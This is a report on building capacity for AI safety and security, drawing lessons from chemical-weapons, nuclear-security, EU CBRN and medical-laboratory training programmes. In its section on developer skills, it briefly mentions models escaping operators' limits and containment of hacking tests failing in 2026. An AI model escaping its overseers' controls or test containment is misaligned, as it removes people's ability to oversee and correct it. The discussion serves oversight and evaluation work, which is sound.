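# International capacity-building for safe and secure AI development

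## What capacity-building for AI safety and security means

Capacity-building is sustained help, such as training, tools, written guidance, money or peer support, that lets people and institutions perform a function themselves. Governments and international organisations have long used it in chemical and nuclear security, medical testing, aviation, medicines and, more recently, cybersecurity, where one country's weak laboratory, airline or regulator can endanger its neighbours. In artificial intelligence (AI), the help goes to developers, who train and release models, and to the national regulators who oversee them. Safety here means keeping a system from causing serious harm through its own behaviour or through misuse. Security means keeping attackers away from a model and the computers that hold it.

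Some people use "capacity-building" to mean any effort to teach someone a task, while others mean new institutions or wider rights and freedoms, according to a primer from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's own definition covers individuals, organisations and whole societies, and includes keeping a capability as well as acquiring one. This broad definition suits AI better, because an official who has learned how model testing works still cannot order a test if the ministry has no budget for one and no legal power to demand access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that governments outside the rich West should go beyond training courses and set up university research centres, fellowships and think tanks.

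Countries also lack different things. Kumar, in *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, a 2025 essay for the United Nations University, distinguishes gaps in infrastructure, public AI literacy, science and technical talent, and policymakers' understanding, and treats the last as the most important. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) describes a slightly different division, which adds the ability to enforce international norms domestically. Talent and enforcement matter most for safety and security, and building a data centre does not provide them.

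### Four instruments and how they should change practice

Training teaches individuals skills so that they do their jobs differently when they return to work. They need the tools and authority to apply those skills, and they have to stay in their posts long enough to do so.

A regional programme lets neighbouring countries share specialists whom none could afford alone, run exercises together and work from materials in a common language. This should change how officials work because they meet the same counterparts repeatedly, see how others handle the same problem and know whom to call when something goes wrong.

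A guidance document is a published, usually non-binding statement of what good practice is and how to carry it out. It saves readers from having to work this out themselves, and it gives regulators and customers a standard to hold developers to. Readers need time and skill to follow it.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent to do its work. It differs from certification, which is an outside body's statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation changes practice through incentives. If customers or governments accept only accredited testers, a tester must meet the criteria to stay in business and keep meeting them at each reassessment.

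Controlled studies in health care have tested several of these mechanisms. *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 337 studies from 64 low- and middle-income countries. The table gives its results for professional health workers, on outcomes such as the percentage of patients treated correctly.

| What health workers received | Comparisons with a control group | Median improvement (percentage points) | Quality of evidence |
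|---|---|---|---|
| Printed information alone | 8 | 1.4 | Moderate |
| Training alone | 78 | 10.3 | Low |
| Supervision alone | 16 | 14.8 | Moderate |
| Training plus supervision | 26 | 18.0 | Very low |
| Group problem solving alone | 12 | 28.0 | Low |

Printed guidance on its own did almost nothing. Group problem solving, in which staff work through a shared difficulty together, worked best and is the strategy in the review closest to what a regional programme hopes to achieve. However, its estimated effect fell to 12.1 points when the reviewers also counted strategies that combined it with other measures. Accreditation fell under "regulation and governance", a category that too few studies had tested alone. Using a statistical model, the reviewers estimated that the whole category added 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 9.7, so the data fit a useful effect and no effect about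 equally well.

Results also varied widely around the medians, and more within each strategy than between strategies. Training alone produced anything from a loss of 19.9 points to a gain of 60.8. More than a third of the studies with a known duration followed the health workers for three months or less, so they provide little evidence about whether a change lasts.

Some of the spread comes from how people teach. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) used the same database and found a median gain of 7.3 points for group courses. Courses did better, by 6.0 to 10.4 points on average, when they included clinical practice or took place where the trainees worked. The length of the course made little or no difference. The evidence was again of low quality, and a nurse following a treatment protocol has a more settled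 task than someone testing a new AI model, so the numbers do not apply directly to AI training. A reasonable starting guess is still that a document needs a person to help apply it, and that practice on the real task helps more than another day of lectures.

### What developers and regulators must be able to do

A developer needs at least five skills. One is dangerous-capability evaluation, which means testing whether a model can give serious help to an attack or escape its operators' limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that brings together governments, companies and researchers, recommends that evaluators separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once safeguards are on. It also recommends testing both the bare model and the deployed system with its tools. A team that tests only the finished chat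 product will miss what a user could do after removing the safeguards.

Developers must also protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The weights are unusually valuable, but protecting them largely requires ordinary computer security, such as access control, logging, and checks on staff and suppliers.

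Containing test environments is a separate skill. An evaluation of hacking ability gives a model tools and targets, and the developer has to make sure the model attacks only those targets. In several tests in 2026, this containment failed. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with little human involvement, need the same control after release. Someone has to decide what an agent may access, which actions need a person's approval, when it must stop and how to undo what it has done. The developer also needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

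The last skill, incident reporting, uses those logs. Staff must recognise an incident or near miss, know whom to tell, and describe the systems involved and the severity of the harm so that outsiders can compare it with other cases.

Regulators must be able to read a developer's safety report critically. They need to identify which version of the model the developer tested, under what conditions, and what the tests left out. The World Internet Conference points out that the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks, risk categories and attack exercises. Officials who cannot judge the tests can therefore conclude little from the scores.

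Regulators must also be able to commission or check a test. They need staff who can frame the question, choose a competent tester, spot a conflict of interest and tell whether a result still holds after a major update, but they do not need a large laboratory of their own. When something goes wrong, they must investigate, which takes legal power to obtain records and enough technical knowledge to know which records to ask for. Then they have to decide whether to allow, restrict or suspend a system, and defend the decision against a company that knows far more about its product.

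*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* cites a 2024 United Nations survey which found that very few countries had regulatory frameworks for the ethical and responsible use of AI, even in their own public administration. The paper adds that a government with a seat in international forums cannot shape norms there without technical staff. This also applies to new forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

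In older fields, a trainer can begin with a control list, which is an agreed list of materials or items whose possession, transfer or use triggers legal duties. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are the standard example. AI has no internationally agreed equivalent, mainly because nobody has found a stable thing to list. A chemical has a fixed formula, but the danger of a model depends on what it can do, which its developer may learn only by testing and which changes with further training and with the tools and permissions that users give it. The World Internet Conference faced this difficulty in defining frontier AI. It defines the term by capability, as the most capable models and the systems built on them, sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute, and accepts that the boundary will move. A list of named models would go out of date within months, and anyone can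 alter an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, into one that is not on the list. Uses are no easier to list, since attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws.

### How to tell whether a programme worked

Trainers commonly judge their work on four levels devised by Don Kirkpatrick and described in *Four Levels of Training Evaluation* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2021). *Kirkpatrick Model*, a guide from UNITAR, the United Nations' training institute, explains the levels in practical terms. The first, reaction, is whether participants liked the course and found it relevant. The second, learning, is what they measurably know at the end. The third, behaviour, is whether they apply it on the job, and the fourth, results, is the effects on the organisation.

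The result that matters in capacity-building for AI safety and security is less harm. The number of people trained is the easiest figure for programmes to report, but it doesn't measure whether harm fell after the course took place.

A trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, shows how little that number can mean. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns (emails that pose as legitimate messages to extract information) to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, as they report in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned who received training and which emails each person got. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. A second kind of training showed people advice when they clicked on a bad link. This training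 cut the likelihood of clicking by only 2%, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. Three quarters of users spent a minute or less on the advice, and a third closed the page immediately.

The content of a phishing email affected whether employees fell for it far more than the training did. A request to update an Outlook password caught 1.82% of recipients, while a notice about a change to the vacation policy caught 30.8%. A manager who counted completed courses could have reported thousands of trained staff, yet by the eighth month more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one phishing link. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports the same failure in a separate large-scale study.

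Training can change behaviour, as the health studies found. But the same headcount is compatible with a gain of many points or almost none, so it does not measure the outcome. Ho and colleagues also measured behaviour, in the form of clicks, rather than the data thefts that clicks can lead to. Measuring the resulting harm will be harder for AI programmes, because the worst harms are rare and a country that suffers none in three years may simply have been lucky. Observed behaviour, such as how a team handles a staged incident or a deliberately flawed safety report, is probably the best evidence that most programmes can collect. The hospital researchers recommended spending on technical measures, namely two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct site. The AI counterpart would be to help a developer set tight default permissions for its agents before teaching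 every engineer to be careful.

### The 24-country readiness assessment

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference published the most detailed recent attempt to compare countries. Its researchers assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, grouped under six headings that include institutions, technical evaluation, incident response and international cooperation. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires incident reporting. For each question, the researchers looked for a public document, preferring laws and official announcements to news coverage. Facts about institutions are current as of 31 August 2026, and records of action, such as enforcement or exercises, go back to January 2024.

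The researchers then gave each country a tier on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The tiers depend on specific combinations of facts rather than a points total, and the researchers published no overall score or ranking. They describe a country in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen of the 24 countries had these for standard-setting, six for incident reporting, and five for risk mitigation and deployment control.

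| Indicator | Countries in Tier S or A | Minimum for Tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | 16 | National AI standards, participating membership of the international AI standards committee, and one supporting item such as a standardisation plan |
| Incident reporting | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and public records of actual incidents received or handled |
| Risk mitigation and deployment control | 5 | Approval or mitigation rules, a procedure for suspension or withdrawal, and an actual intervention by an authority since 2024 |
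| Capacity-building | About 9 | Domestic training, programmes for other countries, published resources and public tools |

The requirements explain part of the gap between 16 and 5. A country can reach Tier A on standards by adopting documents and joining a committee, but it can reach Tier A on deployment control only after an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system. A regulator with sound powers and no occasion to use them gets a B at best. Still, unused powers are untested, and the low count for incident reporting also suggests that governments have written rules faster than they have learned to apply them.

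The assessment has other limits. It relies only on public documents, so a "no" means that the researchers found no evidence, and secretive or poorly documented administrations will look weaker than they are. Only three of the countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are low- or lower-middle-income, while 13 are high-income, so the assessment is of limited use for the places where most capacity-building would happen. It counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy. The writing group was mainly Chinese, drawn from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself, and China is among the countries assessed. But one of the two co-leads works at the University of Cambridge, the outside contributors come from many countries, and readers can recheck any tier against the published criteria.

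The choice of indicators matters at least as much as who wrote them. None of the 22 covers protecting model weights or containing test environments. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* observes that AI indices have begun to copy cybersecurity maturity models, which score institutions on a scale of defined levels, and that this institution-first approach is becoming the default. The conference's tiers take the same approach.

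Indicator 6.3, which scores capacity-building itself, has the same bias. It rests on five facts: whether public bodies train people at home, whether the government runs or funds programmes for other countries, whether public bodies publish guidance or teaching materials, whether domestic institutions offer tools for others to use, and whether anyone keeps all this up to date. Tier A requires the first four and Tier S all five. The World Internet Conference's published shares imply that about nine countries reached Tier A or S. A country that trains its own regulators well but funds nothing abroad cannot rise above Tier B, so the indicator partly measures who gives help rather than who has the skill. None of the five facts concerns what trainees learned or did afterwards. Elsewhere in the same report, the conference proposes judging capacity-building by whether recipients use and maintain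 the tools, yet a country could reach the top tier of indicator 6.3 with tools that nobody uses.

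## Chemical weapons and nuclear security: training built around listed materials

Chemical and nuclear security both rely on control lists. The chemical list mainly determines what companies and governments must declare and open to inspectors, while the nuclear list determines how strongly an operator must guard the material it holds. Both give instructors something concrete to start with, but officials in each field have also had to learn to deal with dangers the lists don't cover.

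### The three schedules and what they trigger

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, counts 193 member countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the treaty.

An annex sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 is for toxic chemicals that states developed or used primarily as weapons and that have little or no peaceful purpose, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry makes in bulk. All three include precursors, the ingredients that could be used to make a weapon. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the thresholds in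 the table.

| Group | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that opens the site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | Any, except at laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared production |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | More than ten times the declaration threshold |
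| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes |

Each country names a National Authority, an office that collects figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW every year. Inspectors use these declarations to pick sites, then check that the activity there matches the declarations. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), explains that governments must also ensure that people make, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes.

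This structure makes much of the training straightforward. A customs officer can learn names and code numbers, a plant manager can compare an inventory with the annex, and a legislator can copy the annex into a statute. An examiner can test each of these skills. But knowing the list does not guarantee good data. Heydenrych reports from a 2024 conference on AI and the Convention that about 70% of import and export data cannot be verified.

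### The general-purpose criterion

The Convention's ban also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules. Its definitions, which OPCW publishes, define a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. This is a general-purpose criterion, a rule that covers any item, listed or not, according to its intended use. The definitions describe scheduled chemicals only as those that the treaty's members have identified for verification.

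The condition on types and quantities lets an investigator examine more than intent. A company that claims to need a few grams of a nerve agent for testing gas masks may be telling the truth, but the same claim about several tonnes is not credible. The treaty's definition of a weapons production facility takes a similar approach to unlisted chemicals, covering equipment for making any chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Very small plants and unavoidable by-products are exempt.

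Chlorine shows why the treaty needs both a list and a criterion. Waterworks and factories use it in enormous quantities, and attackers have used it as a weapon in Iraq and Syria. It appears in none of the schedules, and because it contains no carbon, it is also exempt from the declarations for unscheduled organic chemicals. Listing it would overwhelm National Authorities with reports about water treatment, but while it is unlisted, no routine inspection will spot a diverted cylinder. The general-purpose criterion makes chlorine attacks illegal but does little to help anyone anticipate them.

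The Novichok nerve agents exposed a different weakness in the schedules, because a laboratory making small amounts of an unlisted agent had nothing to declare. Soviet chemists developed Novichoks during the Cold War, but no schedule named them when attackers poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Member states agreed in November 2019 to add several entries, which took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been a related agent that the new entries did not cover. Both poisonings broke the general-purpose rule, which applies whether or not an agent is listed.

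Entries that describe whole families of molecules narrow such gaps, and the schedules already contain several. But a chemist can still make a dangerous molecule outside those families, and the public can learn something from every entry about how such molecules are structured. Officials therefore need to judge an unfamiliar chemical from its properties, the amount and the buyer's explanation. This skill takes longer to teach than a list and is much harder to test in an exam.

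### What the OPCW offers its members

Three articles of the Convention shape the OPCW's help. Article VII requires each country to write the treaty's prohibitions into national law and set up a National Authority, so the OPCW helps governments draft legislation and trains the officials who apply it. Article X covers assistance and protection against chemical weapons, including training for emergency responders. Article XI promotes the peaceful use of chemistry, and much of the technical teaching falls under it.

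In the year to August 2025, the OPCW ran 35 training activities, seminars and workshops for 882 participants from 122 countries (OPCW, *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI*, 2025). That is about seven people per country, so the benefit depends heavily on whether they pass on what they learned.

The best-known course is the Associate Programme, which OPCW (2019) dates to 2000. It takes qualified chemists and chemical engineers, mainly from developing countries, for about two months. They begin at OPCW headquarters, spend three weeks at the University of Surrey in England, where they practise on a model plant, and then go in pairs to chemical companies. They finish by presenting a research project and an industry assignment. In 2024, 29 associates from 29 countries worked at 14 sites in 11 countries. The Rowe reviews of health training suggest that this practical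 work is worth the expense, although nobody has similarly tested the programme against a cheaper course.

By 2025, 639 people from 124 countries had taken part, an average of about five per country over a quarter of a century. The OPCW reports that graduates serve as advisers to their National Authorities and that several have joined its own staff. Those moves benefit the graduates and the OPCW, but a small ministry may lose its only specialist. An alumni association keeps former associates in touch, so those who stay have people to consult.

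Safety and security courses are shorter and reach more people. The OPCW held 14 in the year to August 2025, for some 324 participants from 98 countries. Eight were in person or hybrid and the rest online, including one on preventing explosions in chemical plants that it ran with the University of Wuppertal in Germany. The OPCW also asks its members each year what they need. Fifty countries replied in 2024, and the answers influence the topics of its guidance documents, called "indicative guidelines".

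One set of these guidelines is for small and medium-sized firms, which may store hazardous chemicals without a dedicated safety manager, let alone anyone responsible for preventing theft. A short document with practical measures suits these firms better than a manual written for a multinational company, but they are also the least likely to have staff with time to read it. Judging by the health studies, a visit from a trained adviser would probably help them far more than a revised edition of the guidelines.

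The laboratory programme has the clearest link to a result. The OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories to analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks. As WFUNA explains, these laboratories must keep taking part in proficiency tests to stay designated. The OPCW offers training for the tests, and since 2002 it has also paired strong laboratories with weaker ones, an approach known as twinning. The stronger partner visits, mentors and helps with infrastructure. The assisted laboratory can then take an external test that its mentor does not mark. Comparing pass rates before and after twinning with those of similar laboratories without a partner would come close to measuring the programme's effect.

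Elsewhere the OPCW measures much less. It assesses its Article XI programmes through feedback from participants, institutions and National Authorities, and by following participants' careers. In Kirkpatrick's terms, this measures reaction and gives a rough indication of behaviour. The OPCW has also surveyed its safety and security programme for 2022 to 2024, but what people report about their practice may differ from what an inspector would find. The headline figures count only attendance. Internal oversight has not always made up for these limits. OPCW (2020) lists the six audits and evaluations that the organisation's oversight office carried out in 2019, on subjects such as business travel, recruitment and software licences. The only evaluation concerned the organisation's committees, and none of the six examined whether training worked.

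### The OPCW's AI pilot

The OPCW has begun to teach its members about AI through the same training system. It started a pilot project on AI in chemical safety and security management, and held the first workshop jointly with China in Shanghai in June 2025. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records 39 participants from 28 countries and four days of activities, including 13 presentations, two site visits and a group discussion. Participants learned about AI governance, with China's rules as the main example, and about the use of AI in chemical research, industry and implementing the Convention. They also saw a demonstration of an online tool that maps ways to synthesise known and unknown compounds.

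The organisers claim that the workshop increased participants' knowledge, confirmed that countries were interested and "paved the way" for more training. They give no test scores and do not describe what anyone did differently afterwards, so the only measured result is attendance. The workshop was also mostly lectures, which may be enough to make officials aware of a new problem but are unlikely to teach them to spot a suspicious pattern of requests on a synthesis platform. They would need examples and practice to learn that.

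The OPCW nevertheless plans to repeat the workshop every year and add an AI module to its other courses. It is also exploring whether AI can check draft national laws against the Convention's basic requirements, which would help countries with few specialist lawyers.

An advisory group of scientists went further in March 2026, in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that some member countries have advanced AI and solid data systems, while others lack expertise, money and any adequate framework for protecting sensitive data. It recommended a training programme with six parts:

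- information on the latest AI capabilities;
- recognising misuse of AI, whether malicious or accidental;
- data governance, such as deciding who owns data and who may see it;
- data management, including enforcing those access rules;
- AI-supported simulations, particularly for chemical safety and emergencies;
- guidance on using AI safely in chemical production and research.

Poorer countries could not do all of this at once, so the group proposed tiered guidance that gave priority to core data governance and recognising misuse. This order is sensible because a ministry that has no control over who opens its companies' declarations will create a new leak by entering them into a chatbot.

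The group also recommended twinning for AI, modelled on the laboratory programme. A country with advanced AI would supply training, technical assistance and perhaps software or computing resources. Its partner would bring specific problems and explain the constraints it works under. The group wants clear roles, eligibility rules, practical pilots and multi-year funding. It describes laboratory twinning as a proven success but gives no pass rates. The analogy also has a weak point, because officials who oversee AI have no agreed test of competence like the one for analytical chemists. Without such a test, a twinning scheme could easily end up tracking the number of visits instead of what participants learned.

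Other recommendations deal with the limits of the schedules. AI tools that plan chemical syntheses could help someone find a route to a weapon through uncontrolled ingredients, or design a toxic molecule that no schedule names. The group wants the OPCW itself to study these routes and molecules and to keep a current list of companies that offer such tools, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. It also recommends that workshops with member countries develop a list of warning signs for national authorities. Its suggested signs include buying toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason and making unusual queries on a synthesis platform. Most of the signs describe conduct rather than substances, so officials could also apply them to unlisted chemicals.

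All of this training teaches chemical officials about AI. The group also asks the OPCW to work with AI developers and make them aware of the Convention. Teaching developers to evaluate or secure a model would be a separate job, for which the OPCW has no mandate and, according to the group, too few AI specialists on staff.

### How nuclear security grades protection

Nuclear material is easier to list than toxic chemicals. A nuclear bomb needs one of a few materials, mainly plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and operators can weigh their stocks. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, sorts material into three categories by type and quantity. Enrichment is the share of uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The uranium figures in the table count only that isotope.

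| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 15 g and 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Between 15 g and 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above its natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

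These categories support a graded approach, with stronger protection where theft or sabotage would do more harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and security, recommends physical protection measures for each category. Operators should keep Category III material in an area with limited access, Category II material in a protected area with a physical barrier and intrusion detection, and Category I material in an inner area within that protected area, where fewer people are allowed and the controls on them are tighter.

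The grading saves money and reduces risk. A university with a few grams of plutonium does not need an armed response force, and a country with one small research reactor can concentrate its few specialists there. Some guidance for AI developers uses the same idea in its security levels for model weights.

Governments also decide what kind of attacker the operator should prepare for. Many write a "design basis threat", a description of the numbers, equipment and skills an attacker might have, including help from an insider. The operator designs its defences to meet that threat, and the regulator can test them against it. Two plants with identical material may therefore need different defences if one is in a more dangerous place.

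Even for nuclear material, type and quantity are not enough to decide how much protection is needed. A small block of plutonium metal is far more useful to a thief than the same weight spread through drums of waste, so the United States Department of Energy also grades material by how attractive it would be to a thief. Spent fuel can be so radioactive that it would injure anyone who carried it away, and the treaty lets a country lower the category of some irradiated fuel for that reason.

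The table does not show how much harm sabotage could cause. Fresh fuel for a typical power station is Category III at most, because its enrichment is under 10%, yet an attack on a running reactor could contaminate a region. The IAEA therefore recommends that operators separately work out what a successful attack would release and protect the equipment that prevents a release. To do this, an engineer has to analyse the particular plant. Nuclear trainers thus teach some students to use a list and others to reason about consequences, and a security manager at a reactor needs both skills.

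High-category material can also be poorly protected in practice. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general found broken security equipment and a poor response to alarms. The site had the right category and rules and a large trained guard force, so its failure is a reason to also test how people perform and repair broken cameras.

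### Guidance, training centres and peer review

The IAEA publishes its guidance in a Nuclear Security Series with four tiers. The Fundamentals set out the objective and essential elements of a national nuclear security system. Recommendations describe what a country should do to achieve them, Implementing Guides explain how, and Technical Guidance covers particular tasks in detail. A minister can read only the Fundamentals, while an engineer choosing sensors can go straight to the Technical Guidance. The IAEA can also revise a technical manual when technology changes without asking countries to renegotiate the principles.

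None of the four tiers binds a country by itself, but governments can make them binding by writing them into regulations or licence conditions. Some nuclear supply agreements also require the buyer to protect material in line with the IAEA's recommendations, which gives buyers that want fuel a commercial reason to follow them.

National nuclear security support centres help people apply the documents in their work. A country sets one up to train guards, regulators, customs officers and others. Many centres also give technical and scientific support, such as help with choosing, calibrating and repairing radiation detectors. This support matters because detection training is of little use without a working detector. Japan, South Korea and China all have such centres and also train people from other countries. The IAEA has coordinated an international network of them since 2012, and in 2023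 it opened its own training and demonstration centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where students can practise on real equipment.

A permanent centre can teach in the local language, use national law in its exercises and train replacements when staff leave, but it costs money every year. A country with one reactor may be better off sending people to a neighbour's centre, if the neighbour keeps places open and the two governments trust each other.

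The IAEA runs a peer review service, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which began in 1995. A government has to ask for a mission and agree its scope with the IAEA, choosing from modules on the national system, nuclear facilities, transport, other radioactive material, and computer security. Experts from several countries then spend about two weeks reading laws and procedures, interviewing staff and usually visiting sites. They compare what they find with the Convention and IAEA guidance. Their report contains recommendations, suggestions and good practices that other countries might copy, and the host can later invite a follow-up mission to check its progress.

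Peer review missions teach both sides, since a regulator who reviews another country's reactor goes home with ideas. Reviewers also examine practice on site, which a questionnaire cannot do. But the service is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide problems can choose not to invite a mission, and reports are confidential unless the host releases them. Confidentiality encourages candour and keeps weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how many recommendations hosts have carried out across all missions. The number of missions, like the number of people trained, therefore measures activity rather than results. A follow-up mission provides much better evidence of an individual country's progress, because experts return to examine the same fence, procedure or law.

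Individuals can get a certificate from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental organisation founded in 2008 and also based in Vienna. Its academy offers a foundation course and elective modules for different roles, including executives, regulators and people who manage radioactive sources. Those who pass the exams for the foundation course and an elective become Certified Nuclear Security Professionals. The certificate gives people in a secretive occupation a qualification that employers abroad can recognise. The exams test learning but do not show whether certified managers run more secure sites.

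### The EU's regional centres of excellence

Since 2010 the European Union has funded the Centres of Excellence initiative, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Despite its name, it is mainly a network and a source of projects. In each partner country a "national focal point" coordinates a team from different ministries, and eight regional secretariats connect the countries. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018) gives the initiative's budget as €109 million for 2009 to 2013 and €130 million for 2014 to 2020. By 2025 the European Union counted 63 partner countries and more than 100 projects.

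Support is supposed to be based on a country's own assessment of its needs. The national team fills in a questionnaire with help from the EU's Joint Research Centre, then writes an action plan to address the gaps. The country and its neighbours can use the plan to develop project proposals. Progress was slow. By October 2017, 26 of the 58 partner countries had finished the questionnaire and 18 had an action plan. Countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop, partly because the research centre had cut the staff time for this work from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017, while the number of partners kept growing.

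Where a plan existed, it could be valuable. Georgia's plan listed 30 priorities and 118 measures, and a major donor from outside the EU announced that it would align all its future assistance in this field with the plan. Zambia won the programme's award for the biggest national success after it revised its law and created a counter-terrorism centre with responsibility for these risks. The auditors considered the national teams and the start of regional cooperation the programme's two main achievements. Partners particularly valued staged exercises and wanted more of them in the field. They also liked the technical experts the EU had placed in most of the regional secretariats.

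Project selection was weaker. The European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted proposals first come, first served, without risk-based criteria, and the questionnaire gave little guidance on identifying or ranking risks. As a result, only five of 66 projects dealt exclusively with chemical risks, accounting for 9% of spending, although the EU's intelligence centre considered a chemical threat the most likely. A control list is of limited help to a government that does not know where its dangerous material is, yet only three projects concentrated on identifying which facilities held such material and what they held, the step the Commission's own experts recommended taking first.

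Regional cooperation was also harder than the structure suggests. Countries put their national needs first, and about 70% of project activities were national. Regional meetings generally took place twice a year, and national experts were invited to only one. Some projects repeated introductory courses without reusing existing material, because the online portal that should have held it was incomplete.

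The European Court of Auditors found that unclear objectives and missing indicators had made it "impossible to assess the results in terms of improved capacities". The projects had delivered most of their outputs, such as courses, handbooks and equipment, but evaluators lacked the documents to complete a third of their evaluations. Final evaluations appeared an average of 19 months after a project's last report. Mid-term evaluations, all of them desk studies, often arrived too late for anyone to act on their advice.

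The auditors still concluded that the initiative had helped reduce the threats. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding on measurement, and it is best read as a judgement about structures and outputs. The teams existed, people met, and laws changed in some places. The auditors visited three countries, Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, and received replies from 11 of the 18 national focal points they surveyed, so they had limited means to check how well the other countries could now detect or handle an attack.

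The European Commission's *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* (2025) covers eight projects from 2015 to 2023 and draws on 11 field missions in 13 countries and more than 75 interviews. It found better cooperation between agencies, as well as new operating procedures and guidance that the projects had helped to produce. These findings go beyond attendance at training to changes in how institutions work, but interviews and site visits cannot show what would have happened without the projects.

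The review also found that gains lasted best where a country had made them part of its own systems and budget. They faded when trained staff left, when courses never entered the national curriculum, or when nobody could maintain the equipment. The auditors had found similar problems seven years earlier. Only a handful of training activities had continued after their project ended, and many partner countries lacked basic equipment, so the activities were often too advanced for them.

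## Medical laboratories: accreditation in steps

African medical laboratories have had a clear measure of progress since 2009, which the EU's centres of excellence lacked. Auditors score a laboratory on a checklist before its staff start training and again afterwards. The strongest laboratories can then seek accreditation from an outside body under ISO 15189, the international standard for quality and competence in medical laboratories.

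Few of these laboratories could have met the accreditation standard in one attempt. Luman, Yao and Nkengasong report in *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2* (2014) that a July 2009 survey found 340 accredited laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa, only 28 of them outside South Africa. A hospital laboratory that met a third of the requirements received no recognition for it and had no obvious next step.

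### Workshops between two audits

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the African regional office of the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a training programme called Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA). The US government's HIV programme paid for most of its early work. SLMTA teaches managers to run a laboratory better with the resources they already have.

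The programme begins with a baseline audit, which shows where the laboratory is weakest. Managers and quality officers then attend the first of three workshops. In Tanzania each workshop lasted five days and covered tasks such as controlling stock, maintaining equipment and keeping records. Participants return to their laboratories and carry out an improvement project, such as reducing the number of samples they have to reject, while mentors or supervisors visit to help. The second and third workshops each start another round of projects and visits. An exit audit then shows how much the laboratory's score has changed.

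Supervisors in Tanzania also used their visits to explain in Kiswahili what the workshops had taught in English, according to *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* (Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues, 2026). The standard programme takes 12 to 18 months, but two Nigerian reference laboratories needed two years and seven months (Audu, Onubogu and colleagues, *Improving quality in national reference laboratories*, 2014). Only their managers and quality officers attended the workshops, and they then trained everyone else, which makes supervisors' visits especially important. In the Rowe review of health workers, training with supervision also did better than training alone.

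### The star scale and one hospital's score

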